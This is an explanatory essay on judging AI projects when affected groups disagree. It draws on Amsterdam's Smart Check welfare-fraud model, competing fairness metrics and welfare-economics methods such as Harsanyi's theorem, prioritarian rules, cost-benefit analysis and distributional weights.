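# Judging whether an AI project is good when the affected groups disagree

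## How affected groups come to disagree about an AI project

An AI project is a proposal to build, deploy or host a particular AI system. For example, a hospital may plan to buy a diagnostic model, a town may consider hosting a data centre, or a welfare office may want software that scores applications. Judging a project means comparing it with the alternatives, which always include not doing it. The comparison is simple when everyone gains or everyone loses, but more often some people gain and others lose, and they disagree about what counts as a benefit. A stakeholder group is a set of people whom the project affects in a similar way, whether or not they use the system or had any say in it. Economists, political theorists and moral philosophers have long studied how to reach one verdict when such groups disagree, and public bodies now face the same problem when they consider AI systems.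 Amsterdam left unusually full records of one such dispute.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019. The model scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that seemed to warrant investigation. The fullest history is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms. Under the city's existing procedure, a caseworker reads every application and passes the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant may have to wait for payments they need. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

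City staff hoped to change that. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model's code and documents through a public records request, says the main goal was fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection. Staff also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than the caseworkers. People who receive more than the rules allow must pay the excess back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared more about sparing vulnerable residents that debt than about catching as many fraudsters as possible. According to one internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The city's official entry for the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, also lists keeping welfare affordable as an aim.

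A national algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that a court in The Hague had already ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020. Amsterdam's team therefore chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The final version computed a risk score from 15 items, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged case merited investigation, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

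Late in 2021 the team presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council could advise the city but could not reject the project. In March 2022, after further meetings, it advised the city to stop. The city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), gives three reasons. The council objected to bias in the choice of variables, since it considered it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It also considered the use of personal data out of proportion to the problem, and wrote in its letter that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. More broadly, it objected that the city was running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

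The city treated the advice as a list of problems to fix. Its developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, cut the total number of variables, took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, and continued the project. The Participation Council stopped engaging with it. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had fewer objections, and all three approved it.

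In May 2022 the team tried the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training data, which came from some 3,400 past investigations. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among the cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among those that had not. This was meant to weaken the link the model learned between suspicion and traits that non-Western applicants share. In internal tests after the change, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

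The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April to July, Openresearch.amsterdam to April to August, and Lighthouse Reports to June to August. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers' own mistakes, which the city had measured for comparison, were biased in the same direction.

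There is also disagreement about whether the model did its job better than the caseworkers. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found mostly an increase in investigations and hardly any change in the chance that an investigation would find anything. Its publication *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot biased and ineffective. Lighthouse Reports published its code and the figures behind its analysis, so its account is easier to check than the city's short statement. But those figures are totals that city staff computed from data they could not legally share, and when the staff re-ran parts of the work, they could not fully reproduce their own earlier results.

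The accounts even differ on how the pilot ran. According to the joint investigation, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical description, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. If the technical description is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers relies on comparing different applications from different periods.

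In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who had been advising the city, recommended that it end the project. He argued that using the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need or usefulness to justify it. Later that month the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. On 17 April 2024 the city council backed this decision, which returned screening to the caseworkers. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

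### Two measures of wrongful flagging

Whether the first model was "biased against non-Dutch applicants" depends on which measure of bias one chooses, and by one respectable measure it treated Dutch applicants worse.

The *false positive rate* is the share of applicants with correct applications whom the model flagged. In the first model it was 25.86 per cent for Dutch applicants and 43.88 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants who had made no mistake were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had made none. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged applicants whose applications were correct. It was 39.60 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33.33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

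Both statements describe the same model and the same people. Lighthouse Reports' percentages, converted into counts for a thousand applicants of each kind, make it easier to see how both can be true:

| Per 1,000 applicants (rounded) | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in order | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged although in order | 137 | 177 |
| False positive rate (flagged although in order ÷ all in order) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
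| False discovery rate (flagged although in order ÷ all flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The two rates have the same numerator but different denominators. Fewer of the non-Dutch applications were in order, so 177 mistakes are a large fraction of those that were. The model also flagged many more non-Dutch applicants, so the same 177 mistakes are a modest fraction of all flags.

A short formula connects the quantities. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group's applications that do merit investigation. Let FPR be the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of applications meriting investigation that the model misses. Then for any group and any model that sorts people into flagged and unflagged:

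FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the result to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who published it in 2017. In the Amsterdam figures, the base rate *p* is about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so the first bracket is 0.89 and 1.48 respectively. If engineers rebuilt the model so that, in each group, a third of all flags were mistaken and 60 per cent of the problem cases were caught, the false positive rate would still be about 27 per cent for Dutch applicants and 44 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Only equal base rates or a model that makes no mistakes would remove the conflict, as *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes.

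The three rates cannot all be equal across groups, but two of them can. Amsterdam could in principle have equalised the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, provided that the model caught problem cases among Dutch applicants about 1.67 times as often as among non-Dutch applicants. Such a model may be hard to build, and Dutch applicants with errors in their files might have their own complaints about it. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict when it compares the situation to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. In practice, though, the reweighting shrank the gap in false positives and substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates, as the comparison suggests.

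The city had chosen another measure, the *false positive share*, which divides the number of wrongful flags by the number of people in the group. In the first model it was 13.70 per cent for Dutch applicants and 17.68 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Officials preferred this measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly, and they thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups. Their reasoning is humane, but an equal share can hide an unequal risk. Only people whose applications are in order can be wrongly flagged, so if a group has proportionally fewer of them, each faces a higher chance of a flag. If the developers had brought the non-Dutch share down to exactly 13.70 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being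 flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch one.

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about which measure of fairness matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the choice depends on the decision being made. When authorities decide whom to detain, each false positive means locking up somebody who would have committed no offence, so due process may call for equal false positive rates. For a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal rates of missed cases may matter more. Smart Check fits either description. A flag triggered a second look, but that could mean an official at the door, and a missed error could leave the applicant with a debt. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrongful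 on its face, so someone must show that a gap between two percentages wrongs somebody before it counts as unfair. Dutch law does not remove the difficulty. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report on algorithms and discrimination, notes that lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell how far the statistical methods overlap with the legal test.

All these figures depend on the label "merits investigation", which city staff applied and which the city admitted left room for interpretation. If staff marked non-Dutch files as suspect more readily than equally sound Dutch ones, the difference between 47 and 60 per cent partly reflects how they labelled the files. The true false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be higher than 33.33 per cent, perhaps high enough to erase the apparent disadvantage of the Dutch.

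### Disagreement over facts, interests and values

The people around Smart Check disagreed about several things, and it helps to consider these separately because a longer pilot could have resolved some of the disagreements but would have been irrelevant to others.

The groups disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the model found problem cases better than caseworkers did and whether its bias would keep changing direction from one set of applicants to the next. Evidence can settle such questions, at least in principle. A sound test would have had caseworkers and the model screen the same applications, then sent investigators the flagged files and a random sample of unflagged ones, without telling them who had flagged what. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months of testing and refinement. Some faults also have known remedies, though the reversal of the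 bias is harder to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers in ordinary practice flagged only around 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live use and that the city could easily have raised it.

De Zwart doubted that testing could ever rule out every bias. He wrote to the city that reweighting might even out errors between migrants and non-migrants overall and still leave women with a migration background, or migrant women in particular postcodes, worse off. He had a point, since 1,600 applications yield very few cases once an analyst splits them by nationality, sex and neighbourhood together. Lighthouse Reports found such a disparity among full-time parents, whom the first model wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The gap was wider after the reweighting, and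 the city's bias analysis had not looked at parenthood. More data would reduce the uncertainty, but no finite test covers every combination of traits.

Other disagreements came from conflicting interests. When a project makes some people better off and others worse off, they may oppose each other even if they agree on the facts. Taxpayers stood to save money, and applicants who had made an honest mistake in their papers stood to avoid a later debt. Applicants whom the model flagged despite faultless papers would be investigated and get nothing in return. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, recalled wanting to know whether the system was to her advantage or disadvantage. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, thought such systems make work easier for officials and harder for citizens, because officials can hide behind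 them when something goes wrong.

Evidence can resolve a conflict of interest that rests on a mistake, by showing that a feared loss is small or that a supposed winner gains nothing. When the loss is real, good evidence shows exactly who loses. Parents in Amsterdam, for example, had no particular reason to object to the reweighting until someone measured its effect on them.

Other disagreements were about what is right or what matters most. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use records of past behaviour to judge what citizens will do next. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that the city had never decided on a policy towards profiling or even on what bias is, and that no checklist could answer such questions. All parties could also accept every number in the table above and still disagree about which group the model had treated unfairly, depending on whether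 they gave priority to the false positive rate or the false discovery rate. More data would make these rates more precise but would not show which should take priority.

Evidence can help in disputes about value, since people often rest a value judgement on a factual belief. For example, the Participation Council's second ground was that the intrusion into people's data was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. That figure can be checked. One might also answer that the model looked for errors of all kinds, not only fraud, and that an error can put an honest person in debt. But people who agree on the rate of error may still disagree about how much intrusion it can justify, which is a question of value.

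This explains much of the friction between the council and the city. The developers could meet the objection to using year of birth by changing the model, and they did. The objection that the city was running algorithms on citizens without democratic control was about who should decide, so deleting variables did not address it. When the developers came back with a better model, they had answered perhaps one of the three grounds fully and another in part. De Koning attributed the council's continued opposition to emotion and fear of another scandal. Both may have played a part, but the council had also given reasons that a better model would not address.

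The decision to stop the pilot also combined fact and value, though less obviously. Groot Wassink ended it because nobody could rule out discrimination with certainty. The amount of remaining uncertainty was a factual matter, but counting it against the model rather than the caseworkers was a choice about the burden of proof. The caseworkers could not have met the same standard, since the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials.

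Later findings from elsewhere in the country support Berkers's point that human screening is not a neutral baseline. In 2025 the Dutch labour inspectorate (Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie) interviewed eighteen welfare officers in nine municipalities and discussed fictional cases with them. Even within one municipality, officers differed in how far they adapted decisions to an applicant's circumstances, and the inspectorate concluded that such differences can lead to unequal treatment. The study covered discretion in granting benefits, not fraud detection, and its sample was too small to show how common the problem is. The minister responsible, Aartsen (2026), told parliament that each municipality's own council is responsible for supervising how the municipality carries out the law.

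One can still defend the stricter standard for the model. A flaw in the model affects every file in the city, while a caseworker's prejudice affects only that caseworker's files, and if Kroon is right, applicants find a machine's mistake harder to contest. Whether these differences justify a higher bar, and how much higher, is again only partly a factual question. Van der Vliet did not defend the old system. When reporters asked her about discrimination by caseworkers, she answered that her group had always said it existed.

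### Welfare, preference and judgement

Her answer shows a distinction that discussions of "what the community wants" tend to blur. A person's *welfare* is how well their life goes. Their *preference* is how they rank the options. Their *judgement* is their view of which option would be right, taking everyone into account. The three often agree, but any one of them can differ from the others.

People's preferences differ from what is good for them when they are mistaken about what will happen to them. Before the pilot, a Dutch woman applying for benefits might have welcomed Smart Check because she had heard that the first model was biased against migrants and men. But in the pilot, the model wrongly flagged people in the groups she belonged to more often. This difference can also arise without any mistake, as when a resident who would save money because of the model opposes it out of concern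 for a neighbour.

A judgement about what the city ought to do differs from both a preference and a claim about welfare. A taxpayer may prefer the model because it saves money, yet think that the saving does not justify the intrusion. Van der Vliet's question about her own advantage concerned welfare, while the council's formal advice that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights was a judgement. The council did not claim that each member would be better off without Smart Check, and a calculation showing that most would be better off with it would not have refuted the advice.

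Anyone combining the views of many people has to know whether to collect information about their welfare, their preferences or their judgements. Figures on debts avoided and investigations people went through are evidence about welfare. A show of hands records preferences or judgements, usually without showing which, since one voter may be thinking of the household budget and another of the constitution. Mixing the three risks counting the same thing twice. If a resident opposes the model purely out of sympathy for wrongly flagged applicants, an official who counts both the applicants' loss and the resident's opposition against the model has counted that loss twice.

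There are two broad ways to get from many people's positions to one verdict. *Aggregation* takes people's welfare levels, rankings or judgements as given and combines them by a fixed rule, such as adding up gains and losses or counting votes. In *deliberation*, people exchange reasons and may change their views before anyone reaches a verdict. Amsterdam tried some deliberation when the developers explained the model to the Participation Council, answered its questions and left it time to form a view. The talks led to changes in the model, but the two sides still disagreed. Deliberation may also end in a vote, and often does when there is no time left to resolve the disagreement.

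### An example with invented numbers

Real cases rarely supply the figures that would let anyone compare methods of judging side by side. Nobody measured how much worse off a wrongly flagged Amsterdammer was, or how much better off a taxpayer would have been. An invented case fills the gap. Suppose that a project affects 100 people in three groups, and that a city can deploy a system as it stands (Deploy), change it first (Modify), or abandon it and keep the present arrangement (Drop). The entries give the wellbeing of each person in a group, and higher is better:

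| Group | People | Deploy | Modify | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: residents who pay for the service | 40 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B: applicants who want faster decisions | 35 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C: applicants at risk of wrongful investigation | 25 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

These numbers are all invented and are not estimates of what happened in Amsterdam. The table also measures everyone's wellbeing on the same scale, so a 6 means the same quality of life in group B as in group C, and a step from 3 to 4 is an equal gain for anyone. This requires a strong assumption, that wellbeing is comparable between people, which many economists and philosophers reject. The table also treats groups B and C as separate, but an applicant who hopes for a quick decision may not know until the model has run whether they will be wrongly investigated.

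No option is best for everyone. Compared with Drop, Deploy raises each person in group A by 2 points and each person in group B by 5, but lowers each person in group C by 5. Modify has smaller effects in the same directions, with gains of 1 for A and 3 for B and a loss of 2 for C. Groups A and B therefore rank the options Deploy, Modify, Drop, and group C ranks them in the opposite order. Economists call a change that helps at least one person and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. No move between these options qualifies, because each makes at least 25 people worse off.

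Modify would leave the people in group C worse off than if the city had left things alone. It may look like the natural compromise because no one ranks it first or last, but calling it a compromise assumes that a middle ranking is a merit, which group C has no evident reason to accept.

The case also deliberately excludes disputes about facts, since everyone in it accepts the table. The groups' interests still conflict, and their values may conflict in ways the table does not record. The rankings above assume that people prefer whatever is best for themselves. But a resident in group A who gains two points from Deploy may still think that a city should not reduce 25 of its poorer inhabitants from 6 to 1 for that gain. A member of group C may think that an applicant stuck at 3 under the present arrangement has the stronger claim.

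## Adding up gains and losses across groups

A member of group C who puts another applicant's claim first is weighing one person's loss against another's gain. The simplest way to do this for all 100 people is to add up their wellbeing. Deploy totals 585 points (40 people at 7, 35 at 8 and 25 at 1), compared with 550 for Modify and 455 for Drop. Utilitarians hold that a larger total is better, so on their view the city should deploy the system without changes.

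The case for adding is strong. It gives each person's points the same weight, whatever group they belong to and however sympathetic officials find them. The total also reflects how much each person gains or loses. Deploy gives each member of group B five points and each member of group A only two, a difference that is lost if one only counts supporters. Anyone who prefers Modify to Deploy must justify taking 110 points from groups A and B to give 75 to group C.

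The early utilitarians gave little reason for adding in particular. In his book, Jeremy Bentham told legislators to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves remarks that the book contains no justification for the sum. Her paper *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* examines the best-known attempt to supply one.

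### Harsanyi's theorem

That attempt came from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum from premises that do not mention adding. They concern lotteries, which here means options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities. For a fixed population, the premises in Greaves's version are:

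1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a ranking to be consistent. For example, if X is better than Y, then a coin toss between X and Z must be better than a coin toss between Y and Z. If a ranking satisfies all the axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher probability-weighted average utility. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

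Harsanyi proved that the overall value *V* of an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of the utilities *u* of the *n* people:

V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x), with every weight *a* above zero

The proof starts from the third premise, that two lotteries equally good for each person are equally good overall. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two utilities, and by the second premise it also gives the average of the two overall values. A function that turns averages into averages must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, possibly plus a constant.

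Greaves notes that people who think equality of wellbeing matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the third premise. Suppose the 60 applicants in groups B and C do not know who will be wrongly investigated, and each has a 35 in 60 chance of ending up in B. If the numbers in the table can be averaged like utilities, an applicant can expect 5.08 points from Deploy and 4.25 from Drop. Residents in group A also do better under Deploy, so the premise implies that Deploy is better overall, even though 25 applicants will end up at 1 instead of 6.

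Accepting all three premises still leaves two gaps. The theorem does not fix the weights. Each person's utilities also come from a separate ranking, so they cannot show whether one unit of utility for a taxpayer equals one unit for an applicant. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* therefore describes Harsanyi's results as "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves accepts the point.

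The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out the other gap, which is that utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, whereas the theorem adds up numbers that describe rankings of lotteries. Suppose that for everyone in the example, a guaranteed wellbeing of 4 is exactly as good as an even chance of 1 or 9. Square roots represent that ranking, because the roots of 1 and 9 average 2, which is the root of 4. With equal weights, the theorem would then support adding the square roots of everyone's wellbeing. Those sums come to about 230 for Deploy, 234 for Modify and 211 for Drop, so the city should choose Modify, whereas adding wellbeing itself favours Deploy.

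Greaves replies that the word "well-being" had no settled scale of this kind before decision theory. On her account, Harsanyi made a vague term precise, and his critics are disputing a definition. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer Sen by adding assumptions to the theorem that give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that one reply identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept it as a moral defence.

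Even if Greaves is right, officials have to know where their own numbers come from. Residents who rate their life satisfaction in a survey are not ranking lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem alone gives no reason to add up their answers.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

A *social welfare function* is a rule that ranks outcomes by everyone's wellbeing levels. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Social Welfare Functions* explains that the analyst lists one comparable number for each person's wellbeing under each outcome, then ranks the lists. One way to rank them is to add up the numbers in each list. *Prioritarians* transform each number before adding, so that a one-point gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, recommends a prioritarian rule, which Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, summarises as maximising the expected sum of transformed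 utilities.

The square root is one such transformation. Raising somebody from 1 to 4 adds one unit to the sum, and so does raising somebody from 4 to 9. Under a stricter rule, which economists call *maximin*, outcomes are ranked only by how well off the worst-off person is. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of it, arguing that people would choose it if they did not know which position in society they would occupy.

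| Rule | Deploy | Modify | Drop | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 585 | 550 | 455 | Deploy |
| Sum of square roots | 229.8 | 233.7 | 211.3 | Modify |
| Level of the worst-off person | 1 | 4 | 3 | Modify |

Modify's lead in the second row is under 2 per cent and depends on the choice of transformation. Taking the square root raises each level to the power 0.5. If the analyst uses 0.65 instead, Deploy and Modify score almost the same, and above 0.65 Deploy leads. The analyst would struggle to persuade a divided town that 0.5 is the right power rather than 0.7.

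One can also give group C a weight *w* and leave everyone else at 1. The totals are then 560 + 25*w* for Deploy, 450 + 100*w* for Modify and 305 + 150*w* for Drop. Deploy has the highest total if *w* is below about 1.47, Modify if *w* is between about 1.47 and 2.9, and Drop if *w* is above 2.9. The verdict therefore depends on *w*, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

A weight above 2.9 needs a different justification from a weight of 2. If the 100 people are ranked from worst off to best off under each option, the person at every rank under Modify is at least as well off as the person at the same rank under Drop. Any rule that favours higher wellbeing and ignores who holds which rank therefore ranks Modify above Drop, however much priority it gives to the worst off. Under Drop, the applicants in group B are the worst off, at 3, and group C is the best off, at 6. Anyone defending Drop must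 therefore base group C's claim on something other than low wellbeing, such as a right against wrongful investigation.

### Cost-benefit analysis and hypothetical compensation

Governments rarely have wellbeing scores for everyone a project affects, so they usually add up money instead. In a *cost-benefit analysis*, analysts estimate the most each gainer would pay for the project and the least each loser would accept as compensation. If the first total exceeds the second, the project passes.

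Suppose each resident in group A would pay €60 a year to have Deploy instead of Drop, each applicant in group B would pay €100, and each applicant in group C would accept Deploy if paid €200. The gains total €5,900 and the losses €5,000, so Deploy passes by €900.

The traditional justification is the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the payments are theoretical and would be made in money or goods, not wellbeing. In the example, groups A and B could give group C the whole €5,000 and keep €900. If they did, Deploy would harm nobody, but the test does not require them to pay.

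The test appealed to economists in the 1930s because it seemed to avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Lionel Robbins had argued that economists had no scientific basis for such comparisons, and Hicks credited Kaldor with finding a way around one of the difficulties in the older welfare economics.

Later writers have found hypothetical compensation a poor justification. An essay in The Regulatory Review argues that officials can check without a cost-benefit analysis whether a regulation benefits everyone, and that if it does not, it is hard to see why a payment that nobody makes should console the losers. The compensation test also has a technical flaw, because a change can alter prices so that both the change and its reversal pass, which economists call the Scitovsky paradox. According to *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, analysts consider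 this possibility in theory but seldom in practice.

A more practical problem is that people's valuations depend on their wealth. Someone with little money may accept €200 for an ordeal when a richer person would want at least €250. If everyone in group C were rich enough to ask for €250, the losses would come to €6,250 and Deploy would fail. So a project can pass because the people under investigation are poor.

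In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler and Eric Posner, another law professor, reject the Kaldor-Hicks defence of cost-benefit analysis but still support the method. They argue that overall wellbeing matters morally and that people can compare it between individuals. In *Well-Being and Equity*, Adler considers cost-benefit analysis defensible as a rough proxy for overall wellbeing, though insensitive to how that wellbeing is distributed. This defence is better because it uses the money figures only as evidence about people's lives, so analysts should correct the figures when they have reason to think them misleading.

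### Distributional weights in government

The usual correction is a *distributional weight*, a multiplier that makes a gain or loss count for more when it falls on a poorer group:

weight = (reference income ÷ group income)^*e*

The exponent *e* expresses how quickly an extra pound or euro loses value as people get richer. When *e* is 1, doubling someone's income halves that value, and a higher *e* makes it fall faster. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, sets *e* at 1.3. Its reference income is the national median, adjusted for household size and make-up.

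Suppose that group C's income is half the median, and that groups A and B are at the median. Group C's weight is then 2 to the power 1.3, or 2.46. Its €5,000 loss counts as about €12,300, which is more than the €5,900 that the others gain, so Deploy fails. Any weight above 1.18 would reverse the result, and group C would have such a weight if its income were below about 88 per cent of the median.

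The exponent is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 for the same quantity when it compares present with future benefits, and lists other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. For a group at half the median, these three values give weights of 2, 2.46 and 2.83. The Green Book requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted results side by side, which lets readers see how much of the verdict depends on the weights.

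American policy on distributional weights changed twice in under two years. Circular A-4, the federal government's guide to analysing regulations, did not mention them in its 2003 edition. A new edition in November 2023 allowed agencies to use them, with an exponent of 1.4, if they also reported results in the traditional way. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the new edition's withdrawal in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the Office of Management and Budget, which issues the circular, rescinded the new edition that February and reinstated the 2003 one.

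Critics had objected to the weights on several grounds. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not* argues that they penalise higher-income households considerably, and that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. For example, an agency might protect cheap buildings and let more valuable ones flood.

Defenders answer that leaving out the multiplier is also a choice of weights, since it values a euro equally in everyone's hands. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weighting counts everyone's welfare equally. Its author worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register. If an extra euro matters more to poorer people, the defenders are right that the unweighted sum misstates total welfare. The critics' point about inefficiency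 then concerns output measured in money, not welfare.

Two reasons for weighting are easy to confuse. The first is that money does more for the wellbeing of poor people. The second is that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to people who have little of it. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) recommends weights for the first reason but not for the second. Adler accepts both. He argues in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* that weighted cost-benefit analysis is a practical way to apply a social welfare function, which may be prioritarian (giving extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off). The numbers in the original table already measure wellbeing, so the first reason does not apply to them. Multiplying group C's points by 2.46 because its members are poor would count their poverty twice.

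### Smart Check as a sum

The total depends heavily on which gains and losses it includes, as Amsterdam's figures for Smart Check show. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year, which would have covered the project's whole cost in under three months.

This leaves out the applicants whom the city would have investigated needlessly. Their losses have no price, but for such cases the Green Book suggests calculating a *switching value*, the point at which an unknown quantity would change the verdict, and asking whether the true figure is likely to exceed it. If the model had caused 100 more needless investigations a year than the caseworkers did, each would have had to do €24,000 worth of harm to cancel out the savings. With 1,000 more, €2,400 each would have been enough. If the model had reduced needless investigations, as the city hoped, applicants would have gained as well. The dispute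 over the pilot results therefore affects whether this entry counts as a gain or a loss.

If part of the €2.4 million in savings was benefit money that the city would no longer pay out, applicants would have lost exactly what the city gained from that part. The Green Book treats such payments as transfers, which move money between the government and everyone else without creating anything, so they cancel out in an unweighted sum. With a weight of 2.46 on applicants and 1 on taxpayers, every euro withheld would count as a net loss of €1.46.

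Many people would find it absurd to count an applicant's loss of money that the applicant was not entitled to. An analyst could leave such losses out, but this requires a view about entitlement that adding up gains and losses does not provide.

### Comparison, adaptation and rights

All these methods except the bare Kaldor-Hicks test compare wellbeing between people, and Robbins's doubt about such comparisons persists. Adler answers it with "extended preferences", which are preferences between whole lives, each including the tastes and circumstances of the person living it. In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* he bases comparisons on the extended preferences that everyone would have if they were fully informed and rational. Nobody has observed such preferences, so analysts must estimate them, and their own values may influence the estimate.

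A more modest defence is that rough comparisons are often enough. The weight *w* on group C can also be read as how many of the other groups' points one of its points is worth. Deploy has the largest total unless *w* is at least 1.47, so an analyst who is confident that the true value is between 0.8 and 1.3 does not need to know it exactly. British officials already make comparisons of this sort. The Green Book describes a unit called the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A WELLBY has the same value whoever gains it.

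Measured satisfaction can also mislead because people who have long lived with hardship may lower their expectations, and then report that they are fairly content or stop wanting what they cannot get. Philosophers call these *adaptive preferences*. Suppose the applicants in group C are so used to suspicion that they rate their lives under Deploy at 4, when 1 would be accurate. Deploy's total then rises from 585 to 660, and it overtakes Modify on the sum of square roots, by about 255 to 234.

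Giving group C extra weight does not fix this. Its members, whom the weight is meant to protect, have in effect already discounted their own injury, and they now report 4 under both Deploy and Modify. Any weight therefore adds the same amount to both options, and Deploy stays ahead.

Adler's requirement of full information and rationality is meant to deal with such cases. It works when people have adapted because they do not know that better treatment is possible, but it works less well when they know this and have stopped hoping for it. This is one reason some philosophers measure people's real opportunities, or capabilities, instead of their satisfaction. The problem also arises in AI systems trained on many people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that combined preferences may reflect neither people's welfare nor what is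 morally acceptable.

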